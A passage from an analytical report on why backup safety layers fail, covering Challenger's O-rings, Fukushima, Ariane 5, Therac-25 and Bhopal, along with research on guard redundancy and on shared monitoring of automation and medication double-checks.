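The argument for accepting the risk relied more on the backup seal after the flight of 24 January 1985, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two joints between segments, and in one of them it heated the secondary ring. According to Dunar and Waring, the engineers decided that this damage proved the joint had a redundant seal. By NASA's top-level review in February, Marshall had cut an 18-page analysis to a single page. On that page, Marshall called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", more than two years after NASA had declared that the joint was not redundant.

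NASA's reasoning was circular. In 1983 it had accepted an unreliable secondary ring because, as Lunney put it, "we would expect the primary O-ring to always be there". In 1985 it accepted a damaged primary ring partly because the secondary was there. The reasoning at Three Mile Island had been similar, with each of the two valves serving as a reason not to inspect the other.

The second ring may also have physically harmed the primary ring. Thiokol made the joint's tongue longer than the Titan's to fit the second ring, and the longer tongue bent more easily. The leak check that the second ring made possible pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove. It could also blow holes in the putty that focused jets of hot gas on the primary ring.

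During leak checks, the putty could hide a bad seal by holding the pressure itself, so NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch (psi). At the joint between the booster case and the nozzle, the share of flights with ring damage or gas leakage rose from 12% at 50 psi to 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. At the joints between booster segments, one of the first nine flights had such a problem, compared with more than half of flights after the pressure there rose to 200 psi. NASA had changed to a worse putty in 1983, so the leak check may not explain the whole increase, but both NASA and Thiokol knew that the check was making holes in the putty.

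Adding the backup probably raised the first layer's own miss rate (p′), without anyone becoming careless. Morefield noted that the Titan's single-ring joints had never failed in more than a thousand uses. But this does not show that one ring would have been safer on the shuttle, because the Titan was a smaller rocket with lower pressure and a tighter fit between its layers of insulation.

### The warning of 1985

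On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight launched in April and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had then eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. Only the secondary ring had kept the gas in.

Marshall's engineers blamed the leak check. They thought the putty had held the 100 psi test pressure and hidden a faulty primary ring, and that testing at 200 psi would prevent a repeat. This was plausible, but the flight had also disproved the calculation used to justify flying with erosion. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments.

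The joints between segments were more dangerous because they rotated more. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, made this point to the company's vice president of engineering in a memo of 31 July 1985, reproduced in full in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. If the same thing happened there, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap. He warned that a failure would kill people and be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Boisjoly asked for a full-time team to fix the joint, but did not ask Thiokol to stop the flights. Thiokol set up the team in August, and its five full-time engineers complained that other departments were holding them up.

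Mulloy responded to the June discovery in July by placing a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Under NASA's rules, this meant the shuttle could not fly until engineers had solved the problem or shown it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row and, by his own account, for Challenger's last flight. He told the commission he took a constraint to mean that each flight review had to check whether the latest damage was within past experience. The senior officials who approved launches did not know the constraint existed.

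By December Thiokol was asking NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the redesign had barely begun. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this entry was a mistake.

On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told officials at NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal between segments was the "most critical" concern. They also advised that the shuttle was safe to fly as long as every joint passed the 200 psi leak check. Marshall had already ordered 72 new case segments with a metal lip that would limit rotation, but the permanent changes were 27 months away. The commission thought the August briefing alone should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight.

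### Why cold threatened both rings

Rubber hardens as it cools. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after 10 minutes. Consultants to the House science committee had serious doubts about how well this test represented a ring in flight. Still, the joint opens in about 0.6 seconds, so even the result at 75°F was worrying.

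The two rings were made of the same rubber and were equally cold, so the cold was a potential common cause of failure. It also stiffened the primary ring, which made it slower to seat. This raised the chance that gas would still be leaking past it after the first 170 milliseconds, when the joint has opened and the secondary ring can no longer be relied on.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected it to be about 29°F at launch. Thiokol's engineers explained the timing problem to Marshall in a conference call that evening and recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F. Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by their reasoning but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

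Marshall's managers objected that hot gas had also leaked past a primary ring at 75°F, so temperature could not be the explanation. They were looking only at flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later counted all the flights and found heat damage or leakage between segments on 3 of 20 launches at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 launches at 63°F or colder. Four flights are a small sample, but nobody on the call had compared the two groups.

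Mulloy had better evidence from two laboratory tests at 30°F, in which a ring sealed under pressure that rose as fast as in a real motor. But when Ride asked, he confirmed that the tests used a laboratory device, not an actual joint.

His argument during the call was inconsistent about the backup seal. He told the engineers that the 1982 reasoning for flying with one effective seal still applied. The document containing that reasoning had allowed flights on the basis that nobody could count on the secondary ring. But he also thought that if the cold primary ring failed to seat, gas would rush past it and seal the secondary before the joint opened. He later said "we were counting" on the secondary to seal in the worst case.

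Just before Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, remarked that the leak check left the secondary ring in position to seal. He later said he had meant to point out the danger to the primary ring, but most of the others took the remark as reassurance. During the break, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

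*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the commission's report, recounts that Thiokol came back and recommended launching. The company argued mainly that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. Lund said afterwards that Thiokol normally had to prove its motor was ready, but had found itself trying to prove it would fail, and could not.

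The next morning, cameras recorded black smoke coming from a joint on the right booster just after ignition. The smoke stopped after 2.7 seconds, probably because burned material plugged the leak. Turbulence and rising thrust may have dislodged the plug, and a flame appeared about a minute into the flight.

Nobody can say for certain how each ring failed. *Casing Joint Design* gives a likely sequence in which the cold primary ring could not seat where the metal parts were almost touching. The secondary ring then failed, either because it was too stiff to follow the opening joint or because ice had pushed it out of place. About 7 inches of rain had fallen while the shuttle stood on the launch pad, and tests after the accident showed that freezing water could unseat the ring. The secondary had passed its leak check 28 days before launch, but if ice unseated it, it was useless even in the first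 170 milliseconds, the only period in which Thiokol's engineers had trusted it.

### Did managers knowingly take the risk?

According to the Rogers Commission, managers had plenty of warning and did not act on it. It said NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". It criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice, against its engineers' views, to please a major customer.

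The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same history and disagreed with the commission. She argues that its findings on schedule pressure and broken rules implied "amorally calculating managers" who saw the danger and took the chance in order to launch on time. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concludes that the decision was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. She attributes it to the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organization gradually come to treat departures from its standards as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarizes her argument that NASA came to see the damage to the rings as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely after each repair.

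The commission's account and Vaughan's agree on much of what happened. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette because the agency treated each safe return as a reason to lower the standard a little further, which is close to what Vaughan describes. The commission also found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had believed the risk was critical. The two accounts differ over whether managers broke the rules to keep flying. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that actions she had first thought were violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules".

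The evidence about the secondary ring favours Vaughan. Managers told one another, and later the commission, that they expected it to work, and some engineers agreed. Even Boisjoly testified that the ring's performance in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. Dunar and Waring conclude that Marshall's managers sincerely thought the joint was safe. There is no good evidence that the managers knowingly accepted a serious chance of killing the crew, although they did knowingly accept damaged rings.

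The launch constraint fits her account less well. NASA's rules allowed Mulloy to waive it. According to the commission, the rules also required Marshall to report it to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but Marshall apparently did not.

The managers could have held their belief sincerely and still been negligent. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson objects that Vaughan turns the launch decision into routine business, carried out by administrators who simply followed bureaucratic habit. The objection has force because the managers had the means to correct their belief. They had learned from the 1982 entry that the backup might not work, and from the June 1985 inspection that the primary could fail completely. In an interview two years after the accident, Mulloy himself said that if there had been one fatal error of engineering judgement, it was to see a primary ring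 destroyed and the secondary damaged, and to conclude that this was acceptable to fly with.

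## Which other disasters fit the pattern?

Four more disasters involved a safety layer that was missing or useless when people needed it. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, one tsunami knocked out both the normal cooling for the reactors and most of the emergency power. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a backup computer failed because it ran the same software as the main one. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, lacked some of the safety hardware of an earlier model because its maker relied on software instead. At a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, most of the safety systems were shut down, disconnected or on standby before the accident. Bhopal fits the pattern of false assurance least well because there is little evidence that anyone was relying on those systems.

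### Fukushima: emergency power in the path of the flood

Like the reactor at Three Mile Island, the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi needed cooling after they shut down, and most ways of cooling them needed electricity. If the plant lost grid power, diesel generators were supposed to take over. Batteries could run instruments and controls.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site to 14 metres above sea level. It destroyed most of the generators, the seawater pumps that carried heat away, and much of the wiring, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their battery power. Suzuki (2026) notes in *Issues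 for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that the water also flooded an underground switchboard.

The core of Unit 1 began to suffer damage about three hours after the flood, and the cores of Units 3 and 2 followed over the next three days. Hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, including that of Unit 4, which was shut down for inspection at the time. The hydrogen in Unit 4 had flowed in from Unit 3 through a gas treatment system. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

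The flood at Fukushima Daiichi was a common-cause failure, so more generators in the same place would not have helped. One surviving generator, which was air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps, kept supplying Unit 6. Units 5 and 6 avoided core damage, although they also had less heat to remove because they had been shut down before the earthquake. The grid connection had a similar weakness, because the plant's several power lines came from only two source stations and the earthquake disabled both. A backup line from another company could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match, a dormant failure that a trial connection would have exposed.

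The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total blackout. They also knew that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. TEPCO argued that such a tsunami was improbable and put off countermeasures, and the regulator did not insist on them.

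There is some direct evidence that trust in existing safety layers discouraged people from preparing for those layers to fail. When Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, it explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged loss of AC power, according to the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a civilian group. The regulator told operators that they did not need to consider a blackout because it was unlikely and "other measures were in place". It had them supply a written justification only afterwards. This order suggests that the other measures may have been partly an excuse. TEPCO had separate reasons to resist new rules, which could have interrupted its operations and weakened its position in lawsuits.

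The plant's measures against a severe accident were the next layer, and they were weaker than the layers they backed up. Operators had been free to design these measures themselves, and had planned for internal causes such as human error but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment was less robust than the safety equipment for normal operation. TEPCO's emergency manual assumed that staff could read the reactor's instruments, but many of these had lost power. The miss rate of these measures (q′ in the earlier arithmetic) was close to 1 for the kind of event most likely to require them.

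The National Diet of Japan's commission disputed TEPCO's claim that the tsunami alone caused the accident. It thought the earthquake might have started a small coolant leak in Unit 1, and that one of the unit's emergency power supplies might have failed before the water arrived. It could not settle either question because the equipment was inaccessible. If the commission was right, keeping the water out would not have been enough to protect Unit 1.

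### Ariane 5: two computers with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew, without a crew, on 4 June 1996. Its main computer steered with data from an inertial reference system, a unit that used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to measure how the rocket was pointing and moving. The rocket had two of these units, one active and the other running in parallel on standby, so that the main computer could switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The two units had identical hardware and software, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

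About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software in both units tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent an error report, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket veered and broke up. Its self-destruct system, the last layer of protection for people on the ground, worked as designed.

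The calculation that failed had no use in flight. It aligned the units before launch, and on the older Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a short hold in the countdown would not require a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because engineers were reluctant to change software that worked. The number depended on horizontal velocity and had never grown too large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

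Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked these variables against the rocket's planned path. The project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification.

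A realistic ground test would have revealed the error. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model instead, partly on the grounds that the units' own tests should already have fully qualified them. Trust in an earlier check thus led the project to drop a later one, much as BP sent the cement testers home from the Macondo well because it was confident in its cement.

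Having a backup also made the first unit more fragile. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error it detected. This is reasonable for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy, but a design mistake is present in both units and will shut both down. The board concluded that two healthy units had shut down because of this rule, when they could have kept supplying their best estimates. It blamed a culture that considered only random hardware failures.

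In the beta-factor model, β was effectively 1 for this error, so the second unit gave no protection against it. The second unit still protected the rocket against a broken gyroscope or a failed chip, as its designers intended.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. The X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine used the high current without the target and filter in place, the patient would get a massive overdose.

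The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The same computer positioned the turntable and checked its position, so the check was not independent.

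AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining why.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron and quickly corrected the mistake. The software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. Part of the software then used the new mode while another part kept the settings for the old one.

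The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units prescribed. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

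The display showed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose. As with the water level at Three Mile Island, the fault produced the reading that led the operator to do the wrong thing. During the first accident, she also could not see or hear the patient because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

Trust in the machine's protection also made people less alert. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson cites testimony from an operator involved in one of the accidents. The operator's instructors had told her that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She had become used to error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

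AECL had received several warnings before the accidents in Tyler. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers suspected a faulty switch, although they could not reproduce the fault. They changed the design and claimed the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant to the clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it. In early 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a possible overdose, and AECL answered that the machine could not have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff believed AECL because of the claimed improvement in safety.

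The strongest evidence that the missing hardware mattered comes from the Therac-20, which had the same software error. At a training centre in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the centre, found that the students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways. The hardware had blocked the beam every time, so nobody was hurt, but it had also made a lethal error look like a nuisance, much as the first Lion Air crew's recovery had hidden the danger of MCAS.

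The Therac-25 differs from most of the other cases because its maker, AECL, removed some of the later safety layers after trusting an earlier one, the software, instead of trusting a backstop too much. Cost may have contributed, since Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense. No official body investigated the accidents, and the two researchers worked from lawsuits, correspondence and government records. They could learn little about how AECL developed the software, so its reasons for trusting it are partly inferred.

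AECL recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware protection against software errors. Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that manufacturers of safety-critical systems still often replaced hardware backups with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

### Bhopal: safety systems that were out of service

The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. The plant had several layers of protection against a leak or a runaway reaction. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) describes the condition of these layers on the night of 2 December 1984. It summarizes the investigation by Union Carbide, the American parent company.

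| Layer | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid at about 0°C | Shut down since June, with the liquid at about 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Scrubber, a tower of circulating caustic soda | Neutralize escaping gas | On standby since 23 October; staff had to start it by hand |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance |

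At Bhopal, between 450 and 900 kilograms of water got into a tank that held 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC). At 11 p.m. an operator who had just started a shift read a pressure of 1.7 bar and assumed it was normal. The reading was within the permitted range, but 40 minutes earlier the pressure had been 1.1 bar. Shortly after midnight it went past the top of the gauge. A safety valve opened, and a cloud of gas drifted over nearby housing.

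The true scale of the disaster is still uncertain, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Lessons from Bhopal 40 Years Later* (2024). *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* gives close to 2,000 deaths within a short period, while FABIG's *Union Carbide India Ltd (UCIL), Bhopal, India, 02 December 1984* gives 3,787 deaths and 574,366 injuries.

Union Carbide had reason to know about the danger. *Rethinking Bhopal* reports that on 11 September 1984 the company's management received a safety survey of a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia, which described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in an MIC storage tank. The Institute plant kept its MIC at or below 5°C.

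Working refrigeration would probably have helped. Union Carbide's investigators wrote that a lower temperature would have slowed the reaction and considerably extended the time available, in a passage quoted by *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a document on a campaign website. It is less clear that the scrubber could have helped. A supervisor started its pumps during the emergency, and later investigation suggested that the caustic soda was circulating, although the indicator showed no flow. Gas still came out of the scrubber. Its designers had meant it for normal emissions and for gas vented to lower the pressure in the tanks, so a reaction that emptied a tank in about two hours may have been more than it was designed to handle. The plant's water curtain was not tall enough, according to *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019).

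None of this shows that anyone was relying on the missing layers. The refrigeration had been off for about six months, so at least some of the staff must have known. Loss Prevention Bulletin concludes that the plant let its safety features lapse "without recognising that a hazard remained" after it stopped making MIC in October. If so, people thought they no longer needed the protection, which is a different mistake from thinking they still had it. This explanation does not cover the refrigeration, which was shut off while the plant was still making MIC. The supervisor who started the scrubber presumably expected it to help, but that does not show whether the staff had taken less care beforehand because of it.

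There is better evidence of misplaced reliance on a different layer, the nitrogen that flowed through the tanks to prevent fires. It also kept moist air out of the vent pipes. Bloch and Vaughen argue in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024) that engineers therefore felt able to build the pipes from cheap carbon steel instead of the stainless steel that Union Carbide's standards required. Later the plant began to use nitrogen pressure instead of pumps to move MIC out of the tanks, which meant closing the vent valves and stopping the protective flow. The pipes rusted, the rust turned MIC vapour into a solid that clogged them, and workers had to wash them out with water.

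This account is plausible and fits a 1985 report by Indian government scientists, who found that staff had accepted both the clogging and the washing as routine. But Bloch and Vaughen inferred the engineers' reason for choosing carbon steel.

Investigators also disagree about how the water got in. Union Carbide suggested that it came either from pipes that workers were washing or through the nitrogen line, by accident or on purpose. Bloch and Vaughen suspect that workers flushed a leaking vent valve directly. Union Carbide's version should be treated with some caution because the company faced lawsuits for billions of dollars. One of its investigators also complained that they had been unable to interview the people involved promptly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*.

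### The five questions applied to all eight disasters

All of the eight disasters except Bhopal involved a shared cause. Broken or disabled equipment was less common, so better maintenance alone would not have prevented most of the disasters. These figures do not show how often backstops fail in general, because this report includes only disasters in which a backstop failed or was missing.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random. The pattern supports this criticism, since in most of these cases the holes in the safety layers lined up for a reason that someone could have found beforehand. Kroll and colleagues also argue that the risks behind such disasters were well known but that organizations did not act on them. This is true of Fukushima and Challenger but much less true of Ariane 5, where engineers had looked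 at the variable that failed and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

| Disaster and trusted layer | 1. Did its design cover the event? | 2. Was it in working order? | 3. Could the same cause disable it? | 4. Did people have the information and time to act? | 5. Did trust in it weaken other precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX: pilots | Partly; they trained for a runaway stabilizer, not for MCAS | Disputed; French investigators fault the Ethiopian crew | Yes; the false reading also set off distracting alerts | Little of either | Yes; Boeing accepted a single sensor |
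| Three Mile Island: emergency cooling | Yes for the pumps, no for the operators' training | Yes, until operators cut the flow | Yes; the stuck valve also helped produce the misleading water level | Enough time, but misleading information | Yes; regulators neglected small leaks |
| Deepwater Horizon: blowout preventer | No; the blades needed a centred pipe | No; both control pods had faults | Probably; pressure from the well bent the pipe | The crew missed early signs | Yes in BP's planning; disputed for the crew |
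| Challenger: secondary O-ring | Only just after ignition | Uncertain; ice may have moved it | Yes; cold and joint rotation | None in flight; managers had warnings before launch | Yes; it helped excuse damage to the primary ring |
| Fukushima: emergency power | No; the tsunami was too high | Yes, until the flood; disputed for Unit 1 | Yes; the flood | No; instruments and lights failed | Probably; cost and lawsuits also mattered |
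| Ariane 5: standby unit | No; it covered random hardware faults | Yes | Yes; identical software | Not applicable; the system was automatic | Yes; each unit shut down after any error |
| Therac-25: software checks | No; the safety analysis left out programming errors | No; the software had errors from the start | Yes; the same computer set up and checked the machine | No; the display showed a low dose | Yes; AECL left out interlocks, perhaps also to save money |
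| Bhopal: refrigeration, scrubber and flare | Doubtful for the scrubber | No | Not shown; they went out of service separately | Little; the temperature alarm was disconnected | Not shown for these layers |

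## Does adding a safety layer make people relax the others?

Adding a safety layer often makes people relax the others somewhat, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. In experiments, people who share a checking task sometimes each do less of it, yet pairs generally catch at least as many errors as one person working alone. The disasters are weaker evidence, because inquiries could establish that a trusted safety layer had failed but could rarely show what the same people would have done without it.

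The best evidence from the disasters is written decisions that gave one layer as a reason for doing less about another. US licensing rules did not class either of two valves at Three Mile Island as safety-related, in each case because the other valve was there. NASA's managers cited redundancy when they accepted damage to Challenger's primary O-ring. Such documents are stronger evidence than an investigator's interpretation of a crew's state of mind, such as Hopkins's account of the men watching the Macondo well. They still do not prove that the other layer caused the decision, because an organization that wants to go ahead can often find another reason. NASA might have kept flying because of the primary ring's safety margin alone.

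### Sagan's warning and Bunn's reply

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire for three reasons: shirking and overcompensation, both described at the start of this report, and hidden common causes. With hidden common causes, each added component brings a small chance of a failure that disables all the others. An extra aircraft engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Similarly, a larger guard force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. Overcompensation could lead managers who feel well protected to run more hazardous facilities.

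Only shirking and overcompensation involve anyone relaxing. A hidden common cause can defeat an added layer even if everyone stays as careful as before.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each new guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), which showed that the result depends heavily on this assumption, for which there was no public data. He tried two alternatives, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its previous level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard is effective under each assumption.

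| Guards | Minus 15 points each time (Sagan) | Minus 15% each time (Bunn) | Minus 5% each time (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought Sagan's version was less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse at six guards. This argument is weak, since Sagan's point was that these people may be wrong. Bunn's main point is still sound. Sagan showed that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but not that adding guards has no benefit.

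More guards could also make each one more effective. Some guards at US plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a stronger force to be more likely to fight. A larger force can also keep two people present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. But Bunn added that hurried hiring can mean tired guards, shorter training and laxer background checks. He proposed using data from mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already had to undergo, to find out how guards' performance changes with the size of the force.

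### What the simulation assumed

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer model and found support for two of them, common causes and shirking. Only common causes reduced security on their own. Shirking wasted guards and made the common-cause problem worse.

The equations, which Ghaffarzadegan set out in an earlier version of the paper, largely explain this. The model starts with eight guards at two facilities that need ten between them, and managers hire whenever they perceive a gap in security. The share of guards working for the attackers rises from 0.05% when supervisors can just keep up with the force to 1% when the force is 20% too big for them. The supervisors' capacity never grows, and a single infiltrator eventually makes the attackers eleven times as strong. With those numbers, hiring is likely to backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's proposed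 remedy, expanding supervision along with the guard force, follows from the same assumptions.

In the model, shirking reduces each guard's effectiveness to 70% when there are 1.2 times as many guards as needed, and to a minimum of 55% when there are twice as many. If ten guards are needed, having 12 is therefore worse than having ten, because the 12 do the work of only 8.4, while 20 do the work of 11. A manager who keeps hiring eventually gets enough protection, but at great expense. If effectiveness could fall to zero, as in Sagan's example, more hiring might never provide enough.

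Overcompensation alone did not backfire, because the simulated managers also cut back their hazardous work when security dropped. Over a longer period, it used up the spare security and left the system easier for infiltrators to damage. We can use these results to see which assumptions matter, but not to measure how much real people relax.

### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment on whether two people catch more of a machine's errors than one. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simulated flight, monitoring gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to act, but it failed to prompt them six times when they should have acted and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

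On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. Telling people in advance about both kinds of error did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the study did not test two people giving the screen their full attention. Skitka also did not measure each person's effort, so the pairs may have relaxed or may have made the same mistakes together.

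Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured effort. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system made 144 decisions. Participants could check each decision against the raw data, and the researchers counted how many they checked fully. People working alone checked 112.3 decisions on average. People who believed a partner was checking the same decisions checked 84.6, about 25% fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125.0 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

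If both partners had checked as diligently as the people working alone, and independently, they would have covered about 137. By slackening, the pairs lost roughly half of the extra coverage a second person could have added. The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for pairs.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) then showed that this slackening is avoidable. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and again the pairs did no better than individuals. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals did. People apparently relax more because nobody will know who did the work than because they have a partner.

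The order of work also matters. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither inspector reduced their effort. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. Two independent inspectors who each find 40% should find about 65% between them, so the pairs did at least as well as expected.

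In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. The supposed partner, reliable until then, marked nothing in the last quarter of the images. The second inspectors still found about as many targets there as people working alone, and pairs found 67%, against 36% for individuals. These participants had only one task, and Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in the chemical-plant experiments may have encouraged people to rely on their partners.

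### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, but there is little good evidence that this reduces errors. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. Of these, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one reported only how often nurses complied.

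In the most informative trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals do simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair whose members checked separately. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Two independent checks at the single-nurse rate would have caught about 89%, so the pairs achieved about half of the theoretical gain.

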